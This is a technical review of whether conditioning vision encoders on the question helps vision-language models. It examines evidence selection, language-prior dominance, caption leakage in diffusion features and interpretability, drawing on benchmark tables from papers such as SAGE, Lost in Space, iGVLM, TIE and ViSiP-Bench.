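The researchers selected all of these examples. None of the three papers reports, in its main text, how much of the attention falls inside annotated regions across a dataset. This would be simple to measure where a benchmark supplies bounding boxes. If attention were spread evenly, a box covering 5% of an image would receive 5% of the attention, so one could check how far each encoder exceeds that figure.

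### Does it help to know the question when steering attention?

Attention also depends on the question in models whose vision encoder never receives the question. *SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) shows this with a photograph that contains a menu board and a wall clock. Attention in the middle layers of the language model moves to the menu when someone asks for the price of an espresso, and to the clock when someone asks for the time. To measure the effect, Song and Yoo take the 5% of visual tokens that receive the most attention in each layer and compute how much these sets overlap between questions about the same image. Early and final layers attend to nearly the same places whatever the question, while attention in the middle layers changes with it.

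SAGE (Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis) uses this finding to steer such models without training them. In one layer of the language model, it adds 5 to the attention scores of the visual tokens inside a chosen region and subtracts 2 from the scores of the others. After the softmax, this multiplies the weight of any token inside the region, relative to any token outside it, by $e^7$, or about 1,100. If the region contains 48 of 576 tokens and all scores are equal at first, its share of the attention on the image rises from 8% to 99%.

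SAGE's three versions choose the image region differently, which makes it possible to test whether the question helps. One uses CLIP to score each patch by its similarity to the question. The other two use ViT and DINOv3, vision models that receive no text here, and score each patch by how strongly the model's summary vector attends to it, so their maps are the same for every question about an image. Song and Yoo tested all three versions on four vision-language models, using eleven measures. The table shows the gain over the unsteered model on questions about writing in photographs (TextVQA) and on MMVP pairs, where the model must answer correctly for both of two similar images.

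| Model | TextVQA: CLIP | ViT | DINOv3 | MMVP pairs: CLIP | ViT | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +6.4 | +6.4 | +6.0 | +25.9 | +26.7 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +27.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | +12.6 | +0.2 | +25.9 | +9.2 | +8.4 | +0.3 |
| NVILA-8B | +3.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.5 |

Across the 44 combinations of model and measure, the CLIP map scored best in 15, ViT in 14 and DINOv3 in 14, with one tie between the last two. This is about what one would expect if access to the question made no difference. One small sign in CLIP's favour is that its map raised the score in all 44 cases, while the other two maps lowered it in 3 of their combined 88.

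These gains are upper bounds, because the paper picks the best layer separately for each model, benchmark and source. Some also look too erratic to reflect better selection of evidence. For example, the DINOv3 map adds 27 points on MMVP pairs for Qwen2-VL but almost nothing for InternVL3.

In a stricter test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Song and Yoo chose the layer in advance from attention statistics alone. SAGE still raised TextVQA from 44.0 to 54.6 and GQA from 57.1 to 62.3, but the MMVP pair score barely changed, from 35.6 to 35.7. In the main comparison, the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B started at 11.9 on MMVP pairs, a third of the 7B model's baseline, so its 26-point gain may largely make up for an unusually low starting point.

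When Song and Yoo replaced the region with random tokens, at the same layer and strength, every score fell to slightly below the baseline, so the region's location matters. But they didn't compare the three sources at a fixed layer, and this control can't show whether the question helps to find the right place. They conclude that useful steering doesn't require a map that depends on the question.

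That may reflect the limits of these maps and benchmarks more than the value of the question. CLIP was trained to match whole images with captions, so its scores for single patches may be unreliable. If most questions concern the most conspicuous object in a photograph, a map of what stands out will usually contain the answer too. The fence and the collar are harder for such a map because it ignores the question and marks the same region for both. One could isolate the question's effect by still using CLIP to make the map, but giving it a question about another part of the same photograph.

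### What the Q-Former's outputs keep about position

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. If a single linear layer can do this while the model stays frozen, the vectors encode the property in an accessible form.

*Lost in Space* (Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues, 2024) probed the Q-Formers from BLIP-2's first pretraining stage and from InstructBLIP. Each Q-Former received an image and a text, and the probe received its 32 outputs joined into one vector. On RefCOCOg, the probe predicted a bounding box for the object described in the text. On VSR, it judged whether a caption about the spatial relation between two objects was true. Region Cell Matching divided each image into a three-by-three grid and combined a description of an object with the name of a cell, such as "top left", and the probe judged whether the object was in that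 cell.

They then repeated each task, this time training the Q-Former along with the probe. The table gives test scores. ViLT, a model of similar size that processes image patches and words together, is the comparison.

| | RefCOCOg | VSR | Region Cell Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BLIP-2 Q-Former, frozen | 30.3 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| BLIP-2 Q-Former, trained with the probe | 71.7 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
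| InstructBLIP Q-Former, frozen | 19.9 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| InstructBLIP Q-Former, trained with the probe | 69.3 | 77.0 | 80.9 |
| ViLT | 68.9 | 71.5 | 83.3 |
| Humans | – | 95.4 | 92.3 |

With the Q-Formers frozen, little positional information was accessible, and InstructBLIP was only slightly better than chance on VSR. Joint training more than doubled the score on boxes in both cases, so the 32 vectors can encode position. If the image encoder stayed frozen throughout, its patch features must also have contained this information, and the original Q-Formers did not pass it on.

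They failed even though they had received the description. A text pathway lets a connector select evidence, but what it learns to select depends on training. Pantazopoulos and colleagues blame pretraining objectives that reward the model for matching captions to images and writing captions, but don't require it to locate anything.

Replacing the linear probe with a four-layer one raised BLIP-2's score on RefCOCOg only from 30.3 to 34.5, so the information wasn't just hidden from a linear probe. (The paper also prints 34.49 for InstructBLIP's four-layer probe, which may be a copying error.) Probing earlier layers of the Q-Former didn't help. BLIP-2 scored higher on object categories with larger boxes and lower on those farther from the centre of the image. Pantazopoulos and colleagues infer that the Q-Former summarises the most central things in a picture, which would make a dog's collar a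 difficult target.

None of this measures the effect of conditioning, because the text entered the Q-Former in every condition. Withholding the text from the Q-Former would not give a fair control. The probe would have no information about which object to find, and if it received the text separately, it would have to combine the text and image on its own. For this reason, the study excludes connectors that process the image alone, such as Flamingo's.

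InstructBLIP's Q-Former scored lower than BLIP-2's on every task when frozen, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction training. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suspect that the Q-Former gradually loses detail because a good language model can keep the training loss low without it. The probing texts may also favour BLIP-2, because they are descriptions, closer to the captions of its first training stage than to questions and instructions. Text leakage makes the RefCOCOg scores even harder to interpret, because if a description mentions that a man is on the left, the probe can get part of his position from the words.

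FocalLens's searches by colour are better evidence that conditioning can make a detail more accessible. Text leakage cannot explain the gain over CLIP in these searches, although extra training might explain part of it.

### Does the answer follow the evidence?

One can test whether an answer depends on the image by keeping the question and changing the image, as MMVP does with its paired photographs. LIVE's MMVP score fell only slightly with a neutral prompt, but this is weak evidence about the question's role because the candidate answers can reveal which detail matters. Neither Thirukovalluru and colleagues nor *iGVLM* reports a test that masks or edits the region a question is about.

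Instead, *iGVLM* introduces MM4, a benchmark that keeps the image fixed and changes the question. It has 180 images with four multiple-choice questions each. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, it counts the images on which a model answers at least $n$ questions correctly. A model that guessed at random among four options would answer all four questions correctly on $180 \times (1/4)^4 \approx 0.7$ images on average. The last column below adds up the four counts, which gives the total number of correct answers because an image with three correct answers is counted at $n = 1$, 2 and 3.

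| Model | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 | Correct answers out of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-3B | 165 | 130 | 82 | 27 | 404 |
| iGVLM, Qwen2.5-3B | 164 | 124 | 78 | 29 | 395 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna-7B | 157 | 113 | 61 | 13 | 344 |
| QA-ViT, Vicuna-7B | 162 | 108 | 59 | 11 | 340 |
| iGVLM, Vicuna-7B | 161 | 109 | 58 | 17 | 345 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna-13B | 161 | 113 | 77 | 18 | 369 |
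| QA-ViT, Vicuna-13B | 163 | 115 | 68 | 21 | 367 |
| iGVLM, Vicuna-13B | 161 | 117 | 71 | 23 | 372 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 138 | 107 | 58 | 473 |

The paper concludes that iGVLM's scores fall more slowly than the baselines' as $n$ rises, particularly at $n=3$ and $n=4$. The counts support this only at $n=4$, where iGVLM leads LLaVA-1.5 by two, four and five images. At $n=3$, it trails LLaVA-1.5 with every language model in the table. With a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter language model, it also trails at $n=4$, by 16 images to 19. A count between 13 and 18 out of 180 has a standard error of about four images, so chance could easily account for leads of this size.

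The MM4 totals are more informative. With Vicuna-7B, iGVLM answered one more of the 720 questions correctly than LLaVA-1.5 did, although it scored 4.4 points higher on MMStar. A 4.4-point gain on MM4 would be about 32 more correct answers. The standard error on MM4 is nearly two percentage points, so the test could miss a small benefit, but these results don't support a large one.

The four questions are also less varied than they appear. In all six examples in the paper's appendix, the first two are the same question with the answer options reordered. The paper's plots of question similarity for nine randomly chosen images show three groups instead of four. In effect, MM4 tests a model on three questions per image and on whether its answer to one of them stays the same when the options are reordered.

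In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked the age of a child in a yellow T-shirt and chose option C, four to six years old. When the options were reordered, it chose C again, which now meant zero to two. It answered the other two questions correctly, so this mistake alone kept it from getting all four right. iGVLM-13B got all four right. Both versions of the age question require the same evidence from the same part of the image, so LLaVA's mistake probably came from handling the options rather than from finding the child.

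## Does conditioning weaken or strengthen language priors?

When a model's answer doesn't match the image, it often follows the text. If a model is shown a green banana and asked "What colour is the banana?", it may answer "yellow" because it missed the colour, or because it relied on what it learned from text, where bananas are usually yellow. Researchers call such learned regularities language priors. Prior dominance means that the model answers from its priors and the wording of the question even when the image shows otherwise. Priors can still be useful, since "yellow" is the best guess if the photograph is too dark to show any colour.

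### Measuring prior dominance

The simplest test is to leave out the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes earlier work in which models gave confident and often correct answers about images they had never received. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what was visible in a missing picture. GPT-5 chose a person's arm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall. Qwen-Max named a red and white striped wall, which wasn't among the options. The prompt required a single phrase, which left the models little room to object that the picture was missing.

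Correct guesses of this kind inflate benchmark scores. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that models could answer over 15% of the items in existing tests of language priors without the image. They also found that different models agree on the expected answer less than 80% of the time, so a test that assumes every model expects a yellow banana will misjudge some of them.

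Their own benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes. Each model first answers without the image, which reveals its own prior, and then answers with it. The prior adherence rate covers only the items where the first answer was wrong, and gives the share on which the model repeats that answer once it has the image. A second measure records how far the image moves the model's confidence. With $p_B$ for the probability of the correct answer without the image and $p_V$ for the probability with it, the visual information gain is (leaving out a small constant for numerical stability)

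$$\mathrm{VIG} = \ln\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}.$$

If a model gives "green" a probability of 5% without the image and 40% with it, the gain in log-odds is $-0.405 + 2.944 \approx 2.54$. The image has made "green" much more likely, but if "yellow" still has 55%, the model answers "yellow" and is counted as following the prior.

Instead of removing the image, one can replace it with an unrelated one and keep the text unchanged. An answer that still fits the text but not the new image must have come from the text.

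Other tests use images that contradict common knowledge. A model can fail them for several reasons, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) separate with a sequence of four tests in *VLind-Bench*. One picture shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The first three tests check whether the model has learned that the real statue holds a torch, recognises the statue in the altered picture, and accepts the sword when a sentence states it. The fourth tests its judgement from the altered picture alone, and counts towards the language-prior score only if the model passes the other three. Two more recent benchmarks use related designs. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs each original image with an altered one and distinguishes answers that match the prior from ambiguous ones. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses objects with an essential part removed, and finds that current models consistently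 report the part as still there.

The remaining kind of test asks about objects that are not in the image. The question can be open, as in "Is there a dog in the image?", or contain a false premise, as in "What colour is the dog's collar?" when there is no dog.

### Two opposed arguments

Bayes' rule helps to state what conditioning might change. For the banana, with $I$ for the image and $q$ for the question,

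$$\frac{P(\text{green}\,|\,I,q)}{P(\text{yellow}\,|\,I,q)} = \frac{P(\text{green}\,|\,q)}{P(\text{yellow}\,|\,q)} \times \frac{P(I\,|\,\text{green},q)}{P(I\,|\,\text{yellow},q)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, and the second is the strength of the visual evidence. A neural network doesn't have to follow this rule, but the rule shows when the visual evidence should outweigh the prior.

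The argument that conditioning weakens language priors assumes that models rely on priors when the visual tokens don't clearly contain the relevant fact, and that an encoder with access to the question makes that fact clearer. If the language model then weights that clearer evidence appropriately, it will rely less on its priors.

Conditioning may strengthen language priors because a query's wording can carry assumptions and associations, and a conditioned model passes that wording to the language model twice, once as text and once inside the visual tokens. In an InstructBLIP-type Q-Former, the wording enters the visual tokens through self-attention. If the language model treats those tokens as evidence about the image, it counts the wording a second time. For example, a question about a dog might lead the encoder to produce dog-like features for a cat under a table. Training may do little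 to correct this, because most questions in the training data fit their images.

Invented numbers show how the two effects can combine.

| Visual features | Prior, green to yellow | Evidence from the image | Added by the wording | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-independent | 1 : 20 | 5 : 1 | – | 1 : 4 | yellow |
| Conditioned, no text leakage | 1 : 20 | 50 : 1 | – | 5 : 2 | green |
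| Conditioned, with text leakage | 1 : 20 | 50 : 1 | 1 : 5 | 1 : 2 | yellow |

In the last row, the conditioned features contain ten times stronger evidence than the unconditioned ones, but the answer is still wrong. Both arguments can therefore be right about the same model, though they apply most naturally to different questions. Better evidence should help most when the question is sound but the answer is surprising, as with the banana, while leaked wording should do the most harm when the question contains a false assumption.

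The weakest premise in the argument that conditioning weakens language priors is that the language model will use clearer visual features. Ma and colleagues tested leading models on a picture in which a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the models answered 114, the correct sum. Clearer features might not help if the language model overrides digits that are already legible.

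Their attempts to reduce prior adherence in Qwen3-VL-8B support the same conclusion. Amplifying attention to all visual tokens lowered the rate only from 42.7% to 42.1%. Fine-tuning the model on sentences about rare but real situations, without any images, lowered it to 35.1%. Much of the problem thus seems to come from the language model's priors, which a conditioned encoder doesn't change. But stronger attention can't recover a detail that the visual tokens lack, so the first result doesn't rule out the encoder as a cause of some errors.

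Conditioning may not strengthen language priors if the language model learns to discount question wording that leaks into the visual features. It might learn to do this because it already has the question and can predict what would leak. Training data also contain some questions about absent objects, which penalise a model for treating the wording as evidence that an object is present.

### Caption leakage in diffusion features

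Whether a language model can take a prompt for image content is something Agarwal, Gwilliam and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor*, tested directly. Their vision encoder was a frozen text-to-image diffusion model. To vary how much the prompt counts, they computed the features with and without the prompt and extended the difference:

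$$X = X_{\text{uncond}} + s\,(X_{\text{cond}} - X_{\text{uncond}}).$$

At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ it has its normal effect, and at $s=4$ the model's response to it is four times as large.

They trained only the connector, on 558,000 captioned images, so that a language model could write captions from these features. They used the true caption as the prompt, which was meant to set an upper limit on what text guidance could achieve but also put the answer in the prompt. The next table gives CIDEr scores on COCO photographs for Stable Diffusion 2.1. For comparison, a CLIP encoder without a prompt scored 40.60.

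| Prompt during training | True caption at test | No caption at test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.59 |
| Caption, $s=1$ | 38.10 | 26.60 |
| Caption, $s=1.5$ | 43.53 | 26.43 |
| Caption, $s=4$ | 56.50 | 24.22 |
| Caption, $s=1.5$, sometimes omitted | 41.72 | 29.10 |
| Caption, $s=4$, sometimes omitted | 45.40 | 31.48 |

The score rises with stronger guidance when the caption is available and falls slightly when it isn't. This suggested that the language model was recovering the caption from the visual features. To check, Agarwal and colleagues paired captions with unrelated images and measured how closely the output matched the caption. The $s=4$ model scored 12.97.

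SDXL, a larger diffusion model, leaked far more. With unrelated images it scored 7.32 at $s=1$, 21.39 at $s=1.5$ and 63.48 at $s=4$. Unrelated captions share some wording by chance, so the lowest score may mean little. But 63.48 is well above the CLIP model's score when it described the right picture. The language model was reproducing text that had reached it only through the diffusion model's features. The two diffusion models may differ partly because of where the features were taken. SDXL's came from the output of a transformer block, and in Stable Diffusion 2.1 such outputs responded more strongly to text than the features used in the main experiment.

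The remedy was to omit the caption at random during training, so that the connector also learned from features without a prompt. With SDXL at $s=1.5$, omitting 30% of the captions cut the score on unrelated images from 21.39 to 10.39. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the last two rows of the table show that the models trained this way also wrote better captions without a prompt than the model that had never received one.

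This is strong evidence that visual features can carry a prompt to the language model, and that the language model will output the prompt's content as if it came from the image. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conditioned encoders. Copying a caption always lowered the training loss because the caption contains the answer, whereas copying a question such as "What colour is the banana?" wouldn't lower it.

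As a further precaution in their question-answering experiments, Agarwal and colleagues gave the diffusion model no text in the first training stage and questions only in the second. They combined its features with CLIP's through cross-attention and compared $s=0$ with $s=4$.

| Benchmark | Without the question ($s=0$) | With the question ($s=4$) |
|---|---|---|
| MMVP pairs | 26.9 | 30.7 |
| NaturalBench groups | 14.79 | 15.26 |
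| GQA | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 66.8 | 63.7 |

MMVP and NaturalBench are the most relevant benchmarks, because a model can't do well on either by giving the likeliest answer to each question. Both scores rose a little with conditioning, which doesn't suggest more guessing. But the rise on MMVP is only about six pairs out of 150, and simply concatenating the two sets of features lowered the NaturalBench score from 13.84 to 12.84.

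They also looked at a few examples where the question didn't fit the image. The features changed most across the general foreground, changed diffusely, or hardly changed. The foreground changes are a mild form of what we'd expect if conditioning strengthens language priors, since a question about something absent still alters the features of something present. The examples don't show whether those features came to resemble the absent thing.

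### When does training reward copying the text?

Leakage becomes a problem when a model can lower its training loss by using the leaked text instead of the image. Mao and colleagues warn of this shortcut in encoders conditioned on captions, and it is the reason LIVE's input and target differ.

*Modeling Caption Diversity in Contrastive Vision-Language Pretraining* (2024) describes Llip, a caption-conditioned system in which the vision encoder produces several vectors for an image and a caption determines how to mix them. The result should match the caption if the image is the right one. The paper acknowledges that a network could ignore the image and rely on the caption alone, but argues that negative examples prevent this.

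Suppose a batch contains a banana photograph and a dog photograph. Llip mixes each photograph's vectors under the banana caption, and the result should match that caption for the banana but not for the dog. A network that copied the caption would produce a match in both cases and have a large loss on the dog photograph, so the network has to use the image to tell the cases apart.

Agarwal and colleagues' captioning experiment had no such protection. Every training caption was paired with its own image, and the loss did not penalise descriptions that fitted the prompt but not the image. The same is largely true of conditioned encoders trained on a language model's answer loss, such as QA-ViT and TIE. As in LIVE, their targets differ from their inputs, which removes the simplest reason to copy. But unless the data include questions that don't fit the image, the loss does not train the encoder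 to respond differently when what the question asks about is missing.

LIVE has this gap too. It learns to reject wrong answers to suitable questions, but is trained much less on unsuitable questions.

### Questions about absent objects

POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the image, and half of the named objects are absent. If conditioning made an encoder produce features of whatever object the question names, a conditioned model should answer "yes" too often and score lower. Thirukovalluru and colleagues ran POPE on TIE and on a baseline with the same training.

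| Setting | Baseline | TIE |
|---|---|---|
| 1B language model, one tile | 87.42 | 88.11 |
| 3B language model, one tile | 88.33 | 88.34 |
| 1B, up to two tiles | 87.61 | 88.00 |
| 1B, up to four tiles | 87.29 | 87.87 |
| 1B, up to eight tiles | 87.49 | 87.71 |
| 1B, one tile, twice the training | 87.42 | 87.80 |
| 1B, one tile, 64 visual tokens | 86.34 | 86.38 |

TIE is never behind in these rows, and it leads by at most 0.7 points. The large gap in the run on Cambrian data came from an unusually weak baseline. TIE scored 88.10 when its encoder was given the generic request for a summary at test time, and 88.11 when it was given the real question. Giving the encoder the object's name at test time therefore neither measurably helped nor measurably hurt.

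A score of 88 on POPE must depend mostly on the image, because half of the objects in the questions are absent and a model that ignored the image could do little better than chance. This makes it doubtful that such small gains on POPE arise because the question matters more than the image, as Thirukovalluru and colleagues argue. A simpler explanation is that an ordinary encoder usually preserves coarse facts such as whether an object is present, which would leave little for conditioning to add.

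POPE is also a weak test of the claim that conditioning strengthens language priors. Its questions ask directly whether an object is present, which is a common form in training data and a cue that the object may be absent. Questions with a false premise lack that cue. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks where an absent object is and examines the reasoning that models write before they answer. In one case, the image contained a folded newspaper and the question was about a magazine. The model first called the object a newspaper or a large magazine, then worked out the magazine's position without further questioning whether there was one. In another case, the model noted that there was no license plate but gave a position for it anyway.

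These failures can occur without a conditioned encoder, because the question is in the language model's input and each reasoning step can build on the question's premise. Similarly, when Ma and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its prior adherence rate rose from 42.7% to 47.7%. Conditioning could make the newspaper case worse by moving an ambiguous object's features towards "magazine", or better by drawing out the details that distinguish a newspaper from a magazine. TIE's POPE scores can't show which effect occurs, because answering POPE questions correctly only requires judging whether an object is present, usually without having to tell similar objects apart.

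### Comparisons across architectures

Published scores for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 may not settle whether conditioning helps. In VLind-Bench, a higher language-prior score means less reliance on priors. The last column, calculated from the paper's scores, gives the share of items on which a model passed both common-sense tests. An item counts only if the model also passes the recognition test.

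| Model | Language-prior score | Passed both common-sense tests |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 57.8 | 36% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 42.0 | 24% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 14.6 | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | 0% |

At 13 billion parameters, the model with the question-aware connector leads by 16 points. But the two InstructBLIP models share the same type of connector and differ by 43 points, so the language model affects the score by more than the 16-point gap. Each model's score also comes from a different set of items. InstructBLIP gave no usable answers to the standard prompt, so Lee and colleagues gave it a different prompt with the question at the end. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 also differ in their image encoders, their instruction data and whether training changed the language model.

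Training can matter as much as design. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed the early tests so completely that it received no language-prior score. The same architecture scored 25.0 after further training on AI-generated feedback about its answers.

On ViSiP-Bench, the overall prior adherence rate falls with size in every open model family that Ma and colleagues tested, except between the two largest InternVL3 models, where it stays level. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, it falls from 63.2% with 3 billion parameters to 37.0% with 72 billion. Ma and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't resolve the problem, and the 72-billion-parameter model does still repeat its prior on more than a third of the items. But their claim that scale doesn't reliably help holds only for some categories of question.

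The 24 models in ViSiP-Bench don't include InstructBLIP or Llama 3.2 Vision, and VLind-Bench has no open model with gated cross-attention. Models with gated cross-attention have query-independent visual features, so language priors can't dominate through the question leaking into those features. They could still dominate in other ways. Image information has to enter the language model through the gates, while text vectors pass along its main path, so a model with small gates could still answer mostly from text.

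*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) compared models' attention on prompts that contain example images with captions. InstructBLIP, the conditioned model, concentrated its attention on the visual tokens and ignored the captions, while Idefics2 and the LLaVA models relied mainly on text. InstructBLIP's attention to visual tokens may not mean that it relies less on language, because those tokens can contain words from the instruction. Blacking out the example images also hardly changed the attention pattern, so attention to visual positions doesn't prove that a model uses what the image shows.

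*When Language Overrules* (2025) measures text dominance as the average attention per text token divided by the average attention per image token. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this index rises from 2.26 in the early layers to 33.10 in the late ones. Yet the image tokens together receive 54.4% of the attention in those late layers, and the index is high because that attention is spread over so many tokens.

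This makes the index unsuitable for comparing connectors. If two models each gave half their attention to 40 text tokens and half to the image, the index would be 14.4 (576/40) with LLaVA's 576 visual tokens and 0.8 (32/40) with InstructBLIP's 32. The second model would appear far less dominated by text, although both split their attention equally.

Captioning errors suggest the opposite. In *SAGE: Sink-Aware Grounded Decoding for Multimodal Hallucination Mitigation*, Shukla and Kira (2026) report the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image. They tested seven text-generation methods meant to reduce such errors, and the table gives the results for three of them. Their SAGE is unrelated to Song and Yoo's method, despite the name.

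| Model | Question reaches the connector | OPERA | GIFT | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | yes | 46.7 | 38.8 | 25.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | no | 26.0 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | no | 45.2 | 37.4 | 21.3 |

The closest comparison to InstructBLIP is MiniGPT-4, which also has a Q-Former but doesn't give it the instruction. InstructBLIP made more errors than MiniGPT-4 with all seven methods, and more than LLaVA-1.5 with six. But the captioning instruction is a general request for a description and names no object that could leak into the features. Longer captions also have more chances to include an error, and the two Q-Former models had different training data. The results include no model with cross-attention in the language model, because the fifth model, Qwen2-VL, which the paper describes that way, puts its visual tokens in the text sequence.

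Of these results, only TIE's on POPE and those of Agarwal and colleagues come from comparisons that change the conditioning but keep the same language model and training data. They show small gains or no change on most tests that require the image, which counts against a large increase in the dominance of language priors. Neither comparison includes green bananas or false premises, where the two arguments predict the largest effects, so the evidence doesn't yet favour either argument on those questions.

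## Does the pathway make a model easier to interpret?

Interpreting a model means working out which information it uses for an answer and where in the network it uses it. A separate route between question and image gives researchers well-defined places to look, such as a gate, a cross-attention map or a Q-Former's 32 output vectors. But if the question changes the visual features themselves, whatever a researcher finds in those features may have come from the question or the image.

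### Fewer places to search

LLaVA's language model can move information from image to text in any of its layers. Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision can do so only in their added cross-attention layers, which make up eight of the 40 layers in the 11-billion-parameter Llama model. *From Pixels to Prompts* notes that cross-attention makes the interaction explicit and ties it to specific layers. With a Q-Former, all the image information that reaches the language model passes through 32 vectors.

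The number of places matters because it affects how much computation activation patching takes. In this method, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one internal vector from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that each layer and position needs its own forward pass. Testing all 576 visual tokens at each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model takes 18,432 passes for one question. For a question of 27 tokens, testing every text position at Llama's eight cross-attention layers takes 216 passes, and testing a Q-Former's outputs takes 32.

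Unlike a query-independent encoder, a conditioned one also lets researchers encode an image with and without the text and subtract the results to map what the text changed. Agarwal and colleagues did this with their diffusion features. In one example, the difference was concentrated on an elephant's ears and trunk, although the two sets of features looked much alike before subtraction. When the text was a question about a yellow hat, the difference was strongest at the tops of the men's heads. These are selected examples, but the map isolates the effect of the text, which an ordinary heat map does not.

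### Attention weights

A cross-attention map records how one head weighted the visual tokens for one text position. Researchers have argued for years about whether such weights explain a model's answer. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024), citing Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), describes attention as a plausible but not necessarily faithful rationale, meaning that a map can look like a sensible reason for an answer without being the reason the model gave it.

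One objection to reading attention as explanation is that a head outputs a weighted average of values, but the attention map shows only the weights. In the Q-Former example, the bushes received 8.8% of the attention for either question, but their value was $(0,0)$, so they contributed nothing to the output. If their share rose to 90%, the map would show mostly bushes, yet the head's output would still come entirely from the fence and the collar.

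Many different attention maps can also produce the same output. Suppose a head in Llama 3.2 Vision attends to 2,308 visual tokens whose values have 128 numbers each. Keeping the output fixed puts 128 constraints on the attention weights, and making them add up to one adds another. That leaves at least 2,179 independent directions in which the weights could change slightly without changing the output.

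The reply is that those other weightings are hypothetical, whereas the model produced its output from the one set of weights it computed. This seems right, but it supports conclusions drawn from low weights better than those drawn from high ones. If a head gives the collar's token almost no weight, that token contributed almost nothing to the head's output, unless its value vector is enormous. A token with a high weight may still have contributed little, and later layers may have discarded what it did contribute.

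Attention totals, such as the sums over heads or text positions in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, are useful for deciding which tokens to drop, but they reveal little about why the model gave a particular answer. Explaining an answer requires the weights of single heads at single words, and evidence that those heads matter.

Conditioning also makes InstructBLIP's visual tokens harder to interpret. They can carry the question's wording and have no fixed positions in the picture, so tracing one back to the collar requires combining the language model's attention with the Q-Former's attention over several layers, which gives only an approximate result.

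### Reading a gate and closing it

A gate is a single number, which makes it tempting to read it as the importance of its layer. The number has no fixed scale, though. For any positive $c$ that leaves the first factor between −1 and 1,

$$\tanh(a)\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(x,Z) = \frac{\tanh(a)}{c}\,\big[\,c\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(x,Z)\,\big],$$

so a layer with half the gate and twice the output weights does exactly the same thing. A gate of 0.2 in one layer and 0.4 in another therefore doesn't mean that the second contributes twice as much. Only a gate of exactly zero allows a firm conclusion. The size of the gated output relative to the text vector it joins would be a better measure, and unlike the gate it can differ between questions.

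Closing a gate (setting it to zero) gives causal evidence. Closing every gate in a Flamingo-type model leaves the original language model, so the reference point is a network that works normally without images. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest published test in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. They switched off some of the cross-attention layers in the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision and measured performance as a percentage of the full model's.

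| Cross-attention layers left on | Multiple choice | Open-ended | CV-Bench (spatial) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those between layers 10 and 65 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| Only those outside 10 to 65 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Those between layers 15 and 65 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Only those outside 15 to 65 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

The middle layers are enough for nearly everything these benchmarks test. Llama's 39.5% with only the outer layers is lower than what three other models keep with no image at all. Palacios and colleagues don't report a no-image score for Llama, but their figures for the same seven benchmarks imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps 52% of its performance without the image, InternVL2-8B 47% and a 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision 45%. The outer layers on their own thus seem to pass on almost nothing that helps.

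If the 90B model spaces its cross-attention layers as the 11B model does, the two ranges in the table differ by only one cross-attention layer, layer 13. Switching off layer 13 as well lowers the average by 3.7 points, and adding it to the outer layers raises their average by 5.1 points. It is less clear why multiple-choice scores rose above 100% when the outer layers were off. The full Llama model scored zero on POPE in the same evaluation, while most of the other models scored above 80, so it probably had trouble answering in the expected format. Switching off layers may have reduced this problem without improving what the model took from the image.

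Researchers can run similar tests on a joint sequence by masking the attention from text to image. In *ViCA* (2026), masking this attention in every layer lowered performance by 53.8% across nine benchmarks, and restoring it in only eight layers returned performance to 99.5% of the baseline. So visual information also enters the text in a few layers when the architecture doesn't require it, but the researchers first had to find those layers.

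They chose layers 0 and 1 partly because the text vectors changed most there. One might use the size of such a change in place of a gate value, but a large change is not necessarily important. All the joint-sequence models that Palacios and colleagues tested kept more than 90% of their performance when the image was removed from the first six layers.

A joint sequence also mixes image processing with the transfer of image information to the text, which cross-attention keeps separate. In LLaVA-OneVision, preventing text from attending to the image between layers 6 and 12 did no harm, but skipping those layers' processing of the visual tokens did a lot of harm. The language model was therefore still processing the image before the text used it. In Llama 3.2 Vision, image processing finishes before the language model starts, so disabling a cross-attention layer affects only the transfer.

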